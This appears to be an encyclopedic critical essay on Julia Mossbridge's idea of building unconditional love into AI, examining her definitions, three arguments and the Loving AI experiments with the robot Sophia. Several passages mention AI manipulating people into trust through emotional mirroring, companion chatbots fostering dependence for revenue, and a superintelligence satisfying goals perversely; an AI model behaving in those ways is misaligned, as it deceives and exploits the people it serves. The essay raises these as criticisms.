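# Julia Mossbridge on unconditional love as a route to benevolent AI

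## Who Julia Mossbridge is and what she means by unconditional love

Julia Mossbridge (born 1969) is an American cognitive neuroscientist who has argued since about 2016 that engineers should build unconditional love into artificial intelligence. She led Loving AI, a small project that tried the idea out on Sophia, a humanoid robot with a mobile, lifelike face. She hopes for benevolent AI, meaning AI that doesn't only talk kindly but whose own aims include the good of the people it affects. Her proposal draws more on psychology and spiritual traditions than on computer science, and much of it depends on how she defines love, which has varied over the years.

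### Training, posts and research

Mossbridge studied neuroscience at Oberlin College and the University of California, San Francisco, then took a PhD in communication sciences and disorders at Northwestern University, specialising in how people perceive sound. According to *Julia Mossbridge*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, her postdoctoral work at Northwestern identified brain activity that corresponds to reading ability. It also helped explain the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of reds makes black more likely.

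By 2017 she directed the Innovation Lab at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), a Californian organisation that studies consciousness, and was a visiting scholar at Northwestern. She later co-founded a nonprofit, TILT (The Institute for Love and Time), which makes self-guided software for people recovering from trauma. Its web app, Time Machine, is a kind of audio journal in which users record messages to themselves and practise listening to their own voices with love. TILT has since become Applied Love Labs, and in Buddha at the Gas Pump's 2026 *Julia Mossbridge interview*, she said she was its Chief Science Officer. In *Shifting the Human-AI Relationship*, a preprint she wrote with ChatGPT, Mossbridge (2024) argued that people should treat AI as a learning partner instead of a tool.

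Much of her other research concerns precognition, the supposed ability to perceive events before they happen. In a typical experiment, a computer shows a volunteer calm and disturbing pictures in random order while sensors record heart rate or skin conductance. The researchers then check whether the body reacted differently in the seconds before disturbing pictures than before calm ones, when the volunteer had no way to know which was coming. Mossbridge, Tressoldi and Utts (2012), in *Predictive Physiological Anticipation Preceding Seemingly Unpredictable Stimuli*, pooled 26 reports of such experiments to test a hypothesis they called "unusual", and found an anticipatory effect that they could not explain.

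Most scientists do not accept precognition as real. The neuroscientist Sam Schwarzkopf objected in 2014 that the studies had not ruled out expectation, and he faulted their randomisation and baseline measurements. A volunteer who falls for the gambler's fallacy may brace for a disturbing picture after several calm ones, and in a short or badly randomised sequence that tension can be mistaken for foresight. Mossbridge and her co-authors published a detailed reply. Duggan and Tressoldi (2018), in *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*, updated the analysis and reached the same conclusion, but Tressoldi had worked on the original, so the update was not independent. Some of Mossbridge's own later experiments gave null or mixed results. Her case for loving AI does not depend on precognition being real.

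### How Loving AI began

Mossbridge told Buddha at the Gas Pump that the project started when a man named Jim Grote came to her at IONS and described a dream. He was sitting in a conference room with devastation outside the windows, and someone in the room said, "If only we taught the machines how to love." Grote wanted to prevent that scene and asked her whether people could teach AI to love. In *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia's Robot Love*, Stone (2018) dates the challenge to 2016 and reports that Mossbridge's first reaction was that it sounded crazy, but maybe. Jim and Christina Grote appear in the project's acknowledgements and in her later lists of funders.

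Mossbridge (2017), in *Building What We Struggle to Be*, wrote that donors had offered her seed money for a series of projects on unconditional love. She thought the sum was tiny and doubted that a team could achieve anything real with it in a year. The team she joined included Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation, the home of an open-source AI system. Eddie Monroe, of IONS and OpenCog, led the work of adapting the software. David Hanson's company supplied Sophia, and Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University helped run the first trial there.

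In IONS's *Can Robots Teach You to Love?* (2018), Mossbridge said she was no AI expert, only a human being who saw AI's potential future "as being disastrous" and saw the project as a possible way to shift it.

The team's goal was less settled. IONS's *Loving Artificial Intelligence* (2017) advertised AI with humanity's welfare "coded into its very heart", which is a claim about the machine's own aims. A few months later, *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) set a different goal of building robots that *express* unconditional love toward people and help them to greater well-being. A robot could do that without any significant aims of its own. By 2026 Mossbridge described the outcome similarly, saying that the project had set out to teach AI to love and had got as far as trying to make a robot that could help people love.

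Her larger ambition concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do most of the tasks people can. Barbour's *Love in A.I*, a report on a 2017 talk by Mossbridge and Goertzel, contrasts AGI with programs built for one function, such as recommending films. An AGI could take on tasks that nobody had prepared it for, which is why its aims matter so much.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend or value. It is hard partly because a system can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted, and partly because behaving well while observed does not prove that a system has good aims. Mossbridge has written little about alignment as a technical problem. She comes closest in a 2023 essay for Big Think, where she worries that people would simply have to believe that a superintelligence had benevolent goals, and would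 need to know when it was manipulating them into trusting it.

### Unconditional love in her own words

Mossbridge's plainest definition of unconditional love, from 2017, is "loving without strings attached". Her examples were a parent with a newborn who "has done nothing wrong yet" and an owner whose pet has not needed much lately. These are odd examples because they are easy cases. A parent whose baby has done nothing wrong has not yet had to love the baby despite bad behavior, so we can't tell whether that love has conditions.

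Mossbridge (2022), in *What is Unconditional Love?*, gives two fuller definitions. The short one is a compassionate connection together with the awareness that nothing needs to change in order to feel loved. The long one, which she and her colleagues used with participants in their studies, describes a "heartfelt benevolent desire" that everyone and everything reach their greatest possible fulfilment, whatever that may be. People give this love freely, regardless of merit and without expecting anything in return, and it moves them to supportive action. She equates it with agape, the Greek word that Christian writers use for divine love.

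The short version describes an experience, something like contentment in another's company, while the long one describes a desire for something, which can steer action in a way that contentment may not. Later in the same essay she adds a third formula, "deep acceptance of and gratitude for what is true", which sounds even further from wanting anything to be different. She recognizes that someone who accepts every outcome might be expected to lie around doing nothing, but she replies, as testimony rather than argument, that in experience the opposite happens, whatever logic suggests. The long version is the useful one for AI, since a designer could at least try to give a machine that kind of goal.

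Mossbridge went further in *Spirituality & Tech*, her slides for a 2023 talk in Riga. She described agape as a natural and powerful force, "not human generated" and open to everyone, and grouped it with wind, gravity, magnetism and electricity. She also wrote in the slides, without explanation, that conditional love is an "AND statement" and unconditional love is an "OR statement".

The most likely reading comes from elementary logic, though she may have meant something looser. An AND statement is true only if every part of it is true. Conditional love would then be "I love you if you are kind *and* you are honest *and* you ring on Sundays", which fails if any one condition fails. An OR statement needs only one true part. Unconditional love would be "I love you whether you ring *or* you don't", which cannot fail because one of the two must hold. The alternatives have to cover every case.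 "I love you if you are kind or clever" is also an OR statement, but it describes love that is easier to earn and still conditional, because it excludes anyone who is neither.

### What it is not

It is easy to confuse this love with approval, and Mossbridge works hardest at keeping the two apart. In the 2022 essay she imagines a mother who lifts a car off her child and finds the child horribly injured. The mother accepts what has happened, eventually, but she does not enjoy it or think it right. The Riga slides add that agape needs no agreement and supports healthy boundaries. Nor does it rule out anger. Mossbridge classes unconditional love as a motivation, which can sit alongside any emotion, so an angry person who loves in this way might speak very quietly, or take time to think, or yell because the matter is urgent. (By 2026 she was calling it both a motivation and an emotion.)

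Romantic love differs because it usually has conditions. It centres on one person to the exclusion of others, and the lover withdraws it if that person "messes up enough", as she put it in the interview. She says less about obedience and empathy, but the long definition separates love from both. Wanting someone's fulfilment is different from doing what they ask, since people ask for things that harm them. A person can also have empathy, in the sense of grasping what someone else feels, and still wish them ill, as a good swindler might.

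Suppose a ten-year-old steals money from his grandmother's purse and lies about it. Mossbridge's definition of unconditional love fits a parent who is furious and makes him take the money back, but never lets him think that his place in the family depends on it. A parent who turns cold until he apologises is loving him conditionally until then. One who laughs off the theft confuses love with approval, and one who drops the subject because he begs confuses love with obedience.

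Mossbridge gives a harder example, in which an onlooker sees a parent run into the street and smack a child, and concludes that the parent cannot be feeling unconditional love. She replies that the onlooker has no way to know. The child may habitually stand in front of cars, and a smack may be what a loving parent thought of in that moment. She says unconditional love "does not predict behavior", but shortly afterwards says it "predicts a lot of behavior", chiefly a readiness to change things in ways people generally consider positive.

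Taken together and read charitably, these remarks suggest that love makes good behavior more likely but does not guarantee it in any particular case. That is a sensible view of parents, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to make AI safe, because nobody could tell from a machine's behavior whether it was loving, or rely on a loving machine to behave well.

### An experience or a force

These texts contain two quite different claims. The first, a psychological one, is that people can experience loving and feeling loved in a way in which nothing needs to change. This claim is modest and can be studied. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, Mossbridge and two colleagues gave 35 volunteers a hypnotic suggestion to feel unconditional love, and the volunteers reported feeling more of it. Self-reports are weak evidence, particularly when the experimenter has just suggested the feeling, but the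 claim is not far-fetched.

The other claim is metaphysical. In the 2026 interview, Mossbridge separated "universal love", which she treats as a physical force that connects things and equates with God, from unconditional love, the human experience of becoming aware of that force. She compares the force to the photons in sunlight, which are physical, and the experience to the warmth a person feels on their skin. This distinction is clearer than in the Riga slides, which called both the force and the experience agape. Physicists can calculate how strongly two masses attract each other at a given distance, but Mossbridge offers no such law for love, and no measurement that would come out differently if the force did not exist.

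Her case for AI needs the psychological claim but not the metaphysical one. If the goal is a robot that helps people feel loved, it is enough that people can feel this way and that a conversation can bring it on. Building a machine that itself loves would also require showing that a motivation found in humans can exist in software. The metaphysical claim wouldn't show this. A force open to everything would presumably be open to machines, but machines are already subject to gravity without caring about anyone. And even if atoms are made of love, not every human being is kind.

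### Self-transcendence

Mossbridge calls unconditional love "self-transcendent", a term that links her work to an older psychology of human flourishing. Self-transcendence is a state of reduced self-concern and wider care for others. The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy that runs from food and shelter through safety, love and belonging, and esteem to self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's potential. Goertzel and colleagues use a later version that places self-transcendence above self-actualisation. They describe self-transcendence roughly as pursuing peak experiences associated with serving causes beyond oneself and with a sense of communion with something larger.

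Loving AI made this its goal for the human in the conversation. The team reasoned that people who reach such states feel better and do more for others. Goertzel and colleagues add that the benefits may run down the hierarchy as well as up, so a person need not be healthy and secure first. Their main evidence is a study of a year-long community programme, in which people who took part more fully reported better physical and emotional health. Gains in self-transcendence statistically accounted for that link. They also cite work in which increases in forgiveness and spirituality predicted improvement in depressive symptoms.

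These findings make the connection plausible, but they are correlations. People whose health is improving may find it easier to look beyond themselves, and people who commit to a year of spiritual practice probably differ from those who drop out. The programme study was also not fully independent, since Dean Radin of IONS co-wrote it.

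## Three arguments from love to benevolent AI

Mossbridge gives three reasons for thinking that love could lead to benevolent AI: the machine itself could love, it could make its users more loving, and it could make the people who build AI more loving. She moves freely between these arguments and doesn't set them out step by step, so any numbered version is a reconstruction. They are worth separating because only the first concerns the machine's own aims. The other two, if they succeed, make people better, and those people may or may not then make AI benevolent.

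### Love in the machine

In an interview for The Daily Beast's *Can Your Robot Love You?* (2017), Mossbridge called love an "evolutionary hack", meaning roughly a shortcut around a problem too messy to solve directly. The problem is that nobody can predict what human cultures will produce. Cars, drones and mobile phones are too recent for people to have evolved rules about them. But a father who sees a truck heading for his daughter doesn't need a rule about trucks, because he wants her to live and can work out what to do.

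She grants that people also carry something like a rule against hurting others unless they must. Love adds deep trust, she thinks, and actual help in hard times that nobody could have specified in advance. She compares it to a sensor for such times, which energises people and opens up problem-solving abilities they didn't know they had. Applied to AGI, the argument runs:

1. An AGI will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
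2. Fixed "if… then" rules fail in some of those situations.
3. In people, love prompts help in unforeseen situations, because it does not depend on the particulars.
4. Engineers can give an AGI something that does the same job.

Conclusion: an AGI with love will help people when its rules run out.

The first two premises are solid. Suppose a care robot has a rule to keep a confused old man indoors at night, and the house catches fire. A programmer can add an exception for fires, then another for gas leaks, and will still have missed something. A robot that wanted the man to be safe would need neither exception. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing also proposes love as the answer to a similar worry, that a superintelligence could find a perverse way to satisfy most of the goals we might give it. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse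 their faces into grins.

The argument runs into trouble when it moves from people to machines. Biologists mostly explain parental love by kin selection, in which a gene that makes parents protect their children spreads because the children probably carry it too. Mossbridge says love supports the survival of the species, but natural selection rarely works for the good of a whole species, and the love it does produce is partial. A man who would die for his daughter may do very little for a stranger's. Mossbridge wants machines to love everyone, which is not the kind of love that evolution explains best.

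A machine also has no ancestors, childhood or kin. This doesn't defeat the argument, since designers can copy a result of evolution without repeating the process, as they did with aeroplanes. But aircraft designers knew what lift was. Nobody has an equivalent account of love that an engineer could build from, and knowing that love works in humans doesn't provide one.

Even if someone managed it, love would provide energy but wouldn't determine how it is used. In *Make superintelligence loving*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that a purely loving superintelligence needs to be told exactly what to love. If it loves individuals equally, it may replace humans with insects, because insects vastly outnumber us. If it loves beings in proportion to their intelligence and sentience, it may prefer other superintelligences. Mossbridge's definition is especially vulnerable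 to this objection because it includes wishing the greatest fulfilment for everyone *and everything*. The father with the truck doesn't have this problem because he already knows whose life he cares about.

Mossbridge's own evidence is that people she has watched at work become far more productive and creative when they experience unconditional love. Even if she is right, this supports the conclusion that love makes people more capable, not that it makes them more benevolent. Creativity makes an agent better at achieving its aims, which would be alarming in a machine with bad ones. She replies to doubters that the usefulness of love in AI is an empirical question, that "the proof is in the pudding", and that she could be wrong.

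This is a fair reply, but Loving AI never ran that test. Mossbridge later recalled in Big Think that the team had coded the robot's dialogue as a string of logical statements, and that under her favourite rule Sophia mirrored every emotion except anger and disgust. That is an "if… then" rule, so whatever the robot did for people, its behaviour can't show what a machine would do in situations its rules didn't cover.

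### Love shown to people

Humans are bad at loving unconditionally, Mossbridge wrote in 2017, so perhaps AI could give them the experience of being loved that way. In an interview with Baer (2017) for the Fels Institute of Government at the University of Pennsylvania, she explained what this might lead to. The team had expected people to feel love in general after talking to Sophia and had not expected them to feel it toward the robot. When they did, she concluded that "love arises when we feel loved". From there the argument goes:

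1. AI can make people feel loved.
2. People who feel loved become more loving.
3. More loving people use technology to help others instead of hurting them.

Conclusion: AI that makes people feel loved makes it more likely that people will use technology, including AI, for good.

This argument is much easier to defend because it doesn't require the machine to love anyone, but it is more ambitious than it looks. Goertzel and colleagues imagine that every person on the planet will eventually have one or more robot or avatar companions that offer love and understanding in real time and guide their owners toward greater self-actualisation.

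The second premise leaves open whom people will love more. A person who feels loved by a robot will most naturally love the robot in return. De Freitas and Cohen (2025), in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, argue that such apps can foster extreme attachments of the kind people form with each other. They name two dangers, ambiguous loss and dysfunctional dependence. Ambiguous loss is grief without a clear death to mourn, which a user might feel when a company alters or shuts down a companion. As for dependence, someone who spends every evening with an endlessly accepting companion may have become more loving in some sense, but the people around them won't benefit.

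The third premise is weaker still, for two reasons. The first, which Mossbridge raises herself, is that an action that seems loving toward one person can reduce another's well-being. She asks how anyone should calculate the best action in such a case, and compares it to a driverless car that must hit either a pedestrian or a wall that will kill its passenger. "We don't know the answer either," she says, but she adds that in almost every case the problem doesn't come up.

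That may be true of a fifteen-minute meditation with a robot, but it isn't true of life in general. Driverless-car dilemmas are rare because they require a brake failure and a pedestrian in the way, whereas conflicts of interest arise whenever two people want the same flat. When two candidates apply for one job or two patients need the same liver, loving both of them doesn't tell you who should get it. Love can even make matters worse, as when a manager gives the job to his nephew. Mossbridge could reply that unconditional love has no favourites, so the manager's love is the wrong kind. This answers the objection about nepotism, but it doesn't settle which patient should get the liver.

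The same difficulty arises when the love is in the machine. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving alignment will require machines that care about us as parents care about children. Its author concedes that this would still leave open how to resolve conflicts between different "children". A loving AGI serving eight billion people would face such conflicts constantly.

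The other reason is that a few people can do great harm. Suppose a billion people use a powerful AI system, and one in a million of them, or a thousand people, would use it to hurt as many others as possible. Even if feeling loved reformed half of them, which would be a very good result for any therapy, five hundred would remain. A programme that makes the average user kinder may therefore hardly change the risk from the worst users.

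Mossbridge has not answered this objection directly, but her slides from Riga contain the start of an answer. In them, she advises people who want to bring agape into technology to assume that immature behavior arises from needing more love. If malice comes mostly from unmet need, the worst users have the most to gain. But she offers this as an assumption, and some people who do terrible things were well loved. The approach also depends on the would-be mass murderer agreeing to sit down with the robot.

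### Love among the makers

By 2023 Mossbridge had turned to the people who build AI. She wrote in Big Think that the usual ambition is to make AI so intelligent that it can solve climate change and run international affairs. She proposed instead that one of the first benefits of AGI should be to improve people's emotional intelligence (their skill in understanding and handling feelings) and their capacity to love.

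1. The emotional understanding of AI developers shapes the systems they build.
2. AI can train developers in emotional intelligence and love.
3. The training can come before anyone builds superintelligence.
4. Developers with this training will go on to build benevolent systems.

Conclusion: AI should train its developers in love before they build superintelligence.

Mossbridge proposes that designers with a deep understanding of human relationships join at the very start, before anyone gives developers a list of features to code. They would help make AI trainers that would first teach their own developers and testers, whom she calls "mirror-makers". At every stage of making a new model, one aim would be for the staff themselves to experience love. She also guesses that the change would bring more women and older people into the field, since there is some evidence that they have higher emotional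 intelligence than the young men who dominate it. She suggests that anyone low in a hierarchy has had to learn to read the people above them.

The first premise is plausible and the second is at least testable. The fourth is the weak one, because developers do not decide alone what their company sells. The Gospel Coalition's *What does it mean when a machine says, “I understand how you feel”?* features Rosalind Picard, a pioneer of affective computing, the study of machines that detect and respond to emotion. She worries that companion chatbots come largely from companies that need a lot of revenue to pay back investors. An engineer at such a company may love humanity and still work under commercial pressure. If users stay longer when the chatbot makes leaving feel cruel, the company will notice this in its data, and an engineer who wants to change the chatbot will have to argue against the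 company's financial interest.

Emotional intelligence may not even lead the engineer to take the right side in that argument, because it is a skill, and the people who designed the cruel goodbye probably had plenty of it. Mossbridge also wants to train love, but love is much harder to test for in an employee.

Mossbridge has no direct reply to the commercial objection, and she comes close to conceding it in one of her Riga slides. She wrote that agape is useless for any purpose except "healing and amplification", and that nobody can restrict who has access to it, so "there is no money in it". If that is right, companies under pressure from investors have little reason to pay for it. Companies do, however, make a good deal of money from companion chatbots that seem to love their users.

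### Having, expressing and evoking love

A machine could have love, express it or evoke it, and any of these can happen without the others. A shy father may love his children without expressing it, and an actor may express love for someone he dislikes. Mossbridge gave the best example of evoking love when Baer raised the worry that Sophia cannot return people's affection. She keeps a lizard that she feels loves her, though rationally she assumes the lizard sees "a blur that gives her crickets". Holding the lizard on her chest still feels good, so she thinks a robot that can't love back can still be worth talking to.

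The lizard example works as a defence of comfort but not of safety, because it doesn't matter much whether a lizard loves its owner. If the lizard cares only about crickets, the owner is at worst disappointed. An AGI that ran hospitals and power grids could harm many people if it cared only about something equally unrelated to their welfare.

The project's goal was unsettled partly because the project did not choose between AI that has love and AI that expresses it. According to The Daily Beast, it sought AI with "a radically positive attitude toward life, humanity and themselves", an attitude the machine itself would have. AGI Podcast's *AGI & Unconditional Love* (2018) instead describes research into how AI agents can *communicate* unconditional love.

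On the "having" side, the team extended OpenPsi, a psychological model within the OpenCog software in which emotions are settings that alter how a system perceives things and chooses its actions. Goertzel and colleagues put the word "experience" in quotation marks when describing a robot's emotions in this system, which seems right. Such a setting might one day give a machine something that works like love, whether or not it feels like anything. But in late 2017 the team was still integrating most of this framework into the robot.

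After watching the first trial, Goertzel restated the project's idea more narrowly. It had begun with AIs that express unconditional love. He now thought that a robot could do three things:

- accept people, sometimes better than humans can, because people tend to feel judged by other people
- help patiently with mental and physical "knots", since it never gets bored
- give people the experience of being seen, even when it doesn't fully understand them

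This better describes what Sophia could do, and researchers can study each part of it, but it is no longer about benevolence. A machine can be patient without being benevolent, because it has no other demands on its time. A person who feels seen by something that doesn't understand them is mistaken, even if the feeling is often pleasant.

At the 2017 talk that Barbour attended, Mossbridge was asked how anyone would know if a machine really did love. She said the question is hard because we don't know how to answer it for other beings either. In the end, she thought, we must rely on trust, followed by further analysis. In the podcast episode *Emotional and loving AI with Julia Mossbridge* (Byford and Mossbridge, 2019), she accepted that people may have to use intuition to tell when an AI is conscious. Nobody has a much better test. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman said in the BBC's *'We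 feel it in our bones'* (2026) that no one has a clue how to get any specific conscious experience out of an AI.

For safety, though, analysis should come before trust. When I trust that my sister loves me, I can rely on decades of her behavior and on the fact that she is built much as I am. I have neither kind of evidence for a new AI system, and it may be very good at seeming trustworthy.

### Mirroring and manipulation

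Sophia practised emotional mirroring by copying people's expressions and, later in the trial, their blinks. Mossbridge recalled in Big Think that some participants felt more comfortable with the robot than with a human, despite technical glitches that embarrassed the team. She also warned there that the same method can be used to manipulate people into trusting AI. She thinks the people most at risk are those who believe nobody can manipulate them and who have little insight into their own emotions.

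Her remedy is more emotional intelligence, which may help a person notice that they have warmed to a robot surprisingly fast. But the important question is what the machine or its owner is after, and understanding your own feelings doesn't answer it. The plan is also circular, since the AI trainers who would build up people's resistance to mirroring would themselves mirror their pupils.

Reminding people that they are talking to a machine is not enough either. Mossbridge told Baer that David Hanson likes to leave his robots' heads uncovered so that people see the gears and remember what they are talking to. But in her 2017 account, Sophia's gears and occasional nonsense seemed to make it clearer to people that the robot had no negative thoughts about them. Participants said they knew it had no ulterior motives. They were probably right about Sophia, which was running a research script, but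 the same confidence would be misplaced in a chatbot whose maker needs to sell subscriptions.

### How her position has moved

Mossbridge's 2024 preprint is in tension with that warning. It discusses the possibility that AI will come to hold more power than people, and suggests that genuine emotional connection may work better than the usual response, an ethical framework. When people simply like an AI and feel good around it, the preprint argues, the relationship is likely to be healthier by default. But a year earlier Mossbridge had explained how easily a machine can produce that feeling. The preprint adds that an AI that sees its human teammate as a source of learning is less likely to exploit them. This claim is about the AI's aims, but the preprint gives no way to make an AI see people like this or to check that it does.

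Her fullest recent statement is an interview recorded on 3 May 2026, according to Buddha at the Gas Pump's *The Science of Unconditional Love*. The host expressed the hope behind love in the machine almost word for word, suggesting that if AI had motherly love for the human race, perhaps it wouldn't kill us all. "Well, yeah," she replied, and then warned that most people both love and hate their mothers and might turn against anything with that label. She didn't return to the evolutionary hack or explain how AI would come to have this love.

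She did offer a new link between loving people and loving machines. She told Buddha at the Gas Pump that AI learns from however we are, so teaching humans to love better will help AI "love better or know how to love". If so, love shown to people would eventually change the machine's aims as well. But knowing how to love is different from loving. A system that learned from a kinder humanity would certainly know more about love, and a manipulator needs that knowledge too. Companies also decide which human behavior their models learn from and what to reward, so a kinder public doesn't automatically produce a kinder model.

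She is also more sceptical now about AI improving us. When a listener asked whether AI might steer humanity away from exploiting animals, she called the hope naive. She said AI will do "exactly what we ask it to do" because we are building it as a mirror of ourselves. In 2017, the appeal of a loving AGI was that it would help in situations where nobody had known what to ask.

So her emphasis has moved from the machine to the people around it, though she hasn't renounced the earlier hope. She and some former Loving AI colleagues recently made a web app that pairs people to gaze at each other while a two-minute recording leads them through a meditation on love. She said the team decided to cut the AI out entirely. She hopes to try the app on people divided by politics or war.

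## What the experiments with the robot Sophia measured

Loving AI tested only the first step of Mossbridge's argument about love shown to people, which is that talking to a machine can leave people feeling more love. The team ran a small pilot in 2017 and reported two experiments in 2018. In all three, participants on average reported feeling more love afterward than before. But the team didn't compare Sophia with a human guide or with meditating alone, so it's hard to tell how much the robot contributed to the increase.

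### How the software worked

Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a paper for a 2018 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described the system. A conversation with Sophia went roughly like this:

1. The participant spoke, and Google's speech-to-text software turned the words into text.
2. A dialogue program used the text to choose Sophia's next line from a stock that people had written in advance.
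3. Meanwhile, a camera tracked the participant's face.
4. Sophia spoke the line and copied the participant's expression.

The speech recognition was unreliable. When Stone tried the Loving AI version for Forbes and gave her name as Zara, Sophia called her "Error".

Carole Griggs and Ted Strauss wrote the conversations and meditations, so any love in the words came from them. In *LovingAI*, Griggs describes her job as writing conversations that expressed unconditional love, based on a model of human development she had co-created.

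In the first experiment, a scripting tool called ChatScript chose Sophia's lines. The second used OpenPsi, the motivational model in OpenCog. OpenPsi has a set of goals, each with an "urge level" for how important it is at that moment. Its rules take the form "Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction", and it picks the action that will best satisfy the most urgent goals. For example, if the most urgent goal is to start a meditation and the participant has just agreed to try one, a rule selects the opening line. If the participant has said that they feel silly, another rule might select some reassurance first.

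According to Mossbridge and colleagues, the goals were often just parts of the dialogue to get through, so pursuing them was less like caring than it sounds. A satnav also picks actions that serve a goal, but it doesn't care whether you enjoy yourself when you arrive.

Sophia mirrored participants differently in the two experiments. In the first, it copied facial movements directly, including blinks, without trying to detect emotions. In the second, a neural network classified the participant's expression as happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised or neutral. Sophia displayed a matching expression about two seconds later and no longer copied blinks. The team hoped to stimulate mirror neurons, brain cells that may underlie empathy, but called this an "untested attempt".

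The network classified 63% of faces correctly in a validation test, compared with the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven categories.

The published accounts also differ on what Sophia did when someone looked angry. In the 2018 paper, Sophia's face matched whichever of the seven emotions was strongest. But in Big Think, Mossbridge wrote that the team had Sophia answer anger and disgust with sadness or neutrality. Perhaps the accounts describe different versions of the software. The difference matters because participants' anger and disgust fell during the second experiment, and scowling back at an angry person is a very different treatment from looking sad.

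### The 2017 pilot

Goertzel and colleagues ran the pilot in Hong Kong in September 2017 with ten unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer put on a heart monitor, filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience, talked to Sophia for 10 to 15 minutes, and then filled in the questionnaires again. On average, the volunteers reported more love afterward, particularly toward robots, and a more pleasant mood. Mossbridge wrote that every participant's heart rate fell.

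One man had written "AI IS FAKE" on his form beforehand. He said afterwards that he felt disconnected from Sophia, but his heart had slowed and his love score had risen. Mossbridge concluded that he "didn't want to be affected, but he was". I doubt that his heart rate shows this. Most people's hearts slow down when they sit quietly for a quarter of an hour after arriving at a laboratory.

The most striking session resulted from a malfunction. Eddie Monroe noticed that Sophia had said nothing for eight minutes. He looked through the window and saw the participant sitting serenely with his eyes closed. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the team had added blink mirroring the night before. The man later said that he had had a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected that it might have been less profound if Sophia had worked properly. If so, the silence helped him more than the dialogue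 did, and he might have benefited as much from sitting quietly without a robot.

Goertzel and colleagues called the results "preliminary and inconclusive" and noted the lack of matched controls. They offered one argument that participants weren't just giving the answers the team wanted. People trying to please would have improved on every measure, they reasoned, but participants' arousal (how keyed up they felt) hadn't changed. This argument is weak, because a person who guesses that the researchers want more love may not know what they want to happen to arousal. In the 2018 paper, the team predicted that arousal would fall and counted the lack of a significant change as a failed prediction.

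### The two larger experiments

In the first experiment in the 2018 paper, 26 participants each talked to Sophia for 15 minutes. In the second, 35 participants talked for 25 minutes to Sophia, to an animated avatar with a face and voice, or to a voice from a laptop with a blank screen. Everyone answered questions about mood and love before and after.

The table shows the changes Mossbridge and colleagues found. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if there were no change on average. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

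| Measure | 26 people | 35 people |
|---|---|---|
| Love | up (p < 0.002) | up (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | up (p < 0.02) | up (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | up (p < 0.005) | no significant change |
| Arousal | no significant change | no significant change |
| Heart-rate variability | up (p < 0.02) | not reported |
| Anger in the face | not reported | down (p < 0.000002) |
| Disgust in the face | not reported | down (p < 0.03) |
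| Sadness in the face | not reported | up (p < 0.005) |

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and the team took its rise as a sign that people's minds were working less hard. The paper reports that love increased but doesn't give average love scores, so readers can't tell by how much.

It is also unclear whether the pilot's ten volunteers are among the 26. Both studies took place in Hong Kong in 2017, apparently starting in the same month, and Goertzel and colleagues had promised a later publication that would cover the pilot. But the pilot's volunteers were unpaid, while the 26 each received 40 Hong Kong dollars (about five US dollars), according to draft text left in the file of the 2018 paper. This difference suggests that they were different people. If the groups do overlap, the first experiment is partly the same study as the pilot and not a separate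 confirmation of it.

In the second experiment, people whose faces had become sadder and less happy by the time they opened their eyes after the second of two meditations tended to report a bigger increase in love. Together, the changes in facial sadness and happiness accounted for about 31% of the variation in how much love scores changed (r² = 0.311, p < 0.003). This result excited Mossbridge most, and she recalled shouting "Eureka!" when she found it.

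This result is probably not just noise, since it survived a correction for the four predictions the team had tried. But Mossbridge also reported that the network did not reliably distinguish sadness from neutrality, and someone who has just meditated for five minutes is likely to have a slack, neutral face. The result may therefore mean that people who relaxed more during the meditation felt more loving afterward, which is plausible but unremarkable.

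The evidence that mirroring improved people's moods is weaker. In the groups that could see a face, the team measured how closely the android's expressions tracked the participant's for each of seven emotions, and used all seven scores to predict changes in mood. The r² was 0.676, but with seven predictors and about two dozen people, chance alone would produce an r² of around 0.3 on average. Only two emotions predicted mood significantly. People's moods improved more when the android tracked their surprise, and less when it tracked their fear. Mirroring the other five made no detectable difference, which is odd if being mirrored is what makes people feel good.

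### Whether the robot caused the change

Mossbridge and colleagues concluded that the effects with the robot and the animated avatar "were due to the technology itself, rather than response bias or experimenter style". Their main reason was that love scores hardly moved in the voice-only group, who talked to the same AI with the same voice. If people were only trying to please the experimenters, they should have done so in that group too.

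The results don't support this argument, although it is reasonable and the voice-only group is the closest thing in the study to a recorded meditation. The rise in love was not significant in either the robot or the avatar group. The rise in unconditional love was significant with the robot (p < 0.05) and narrowly missed significance with the avatar (p < 0.07). To show that a visible face matters, the team needed to compare the groups' changes directly, but they report no such test. With about a dozen people per group, two groups' p-values can easily fall on different sides of 0.05 even when the real difference between the groups is tiny or zero.

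Even a real difference would not rule out response bias. People who meet a famous robot probably expect more from the session than people who get a blank laptop. The team didn't tell participants that the conversation concerned self-transcendence, but it asked about their feelings of love both before and after they sat with an android, so many people could guess what result the researchers hoped for.

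A convincing study would need at least three other groups, assigned at random: one with a human reading Sophia's script, one with an audio recording of the meditations, and one with Sophia running its ordinary software. The last group matters because people seem to warm to Sophia even without a loving script. A reporter for Quartz watched visitors at an event in Hong Kong chat with Sophia in its normal chatbot mode and was surprised by how much warmth they showed, even though it often answered off topic and told one woman that her reply was "a bit terse". The visitors were not typical, since they had come for a day about higher consciousness. The linguist Nick Enfield, who watched parts of the conversation, thought that people overlook such lapses because they know they are talking to a robot. This might also explain why Loving AI's many glitches did so little harm.

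The studies measured only people, through their questionnaire answers, heartbeats and facial expressions. Better controls could therefore establish whether Sophia makes people feel more loving, but not that a machine is benevolent.

### The Time Machine app

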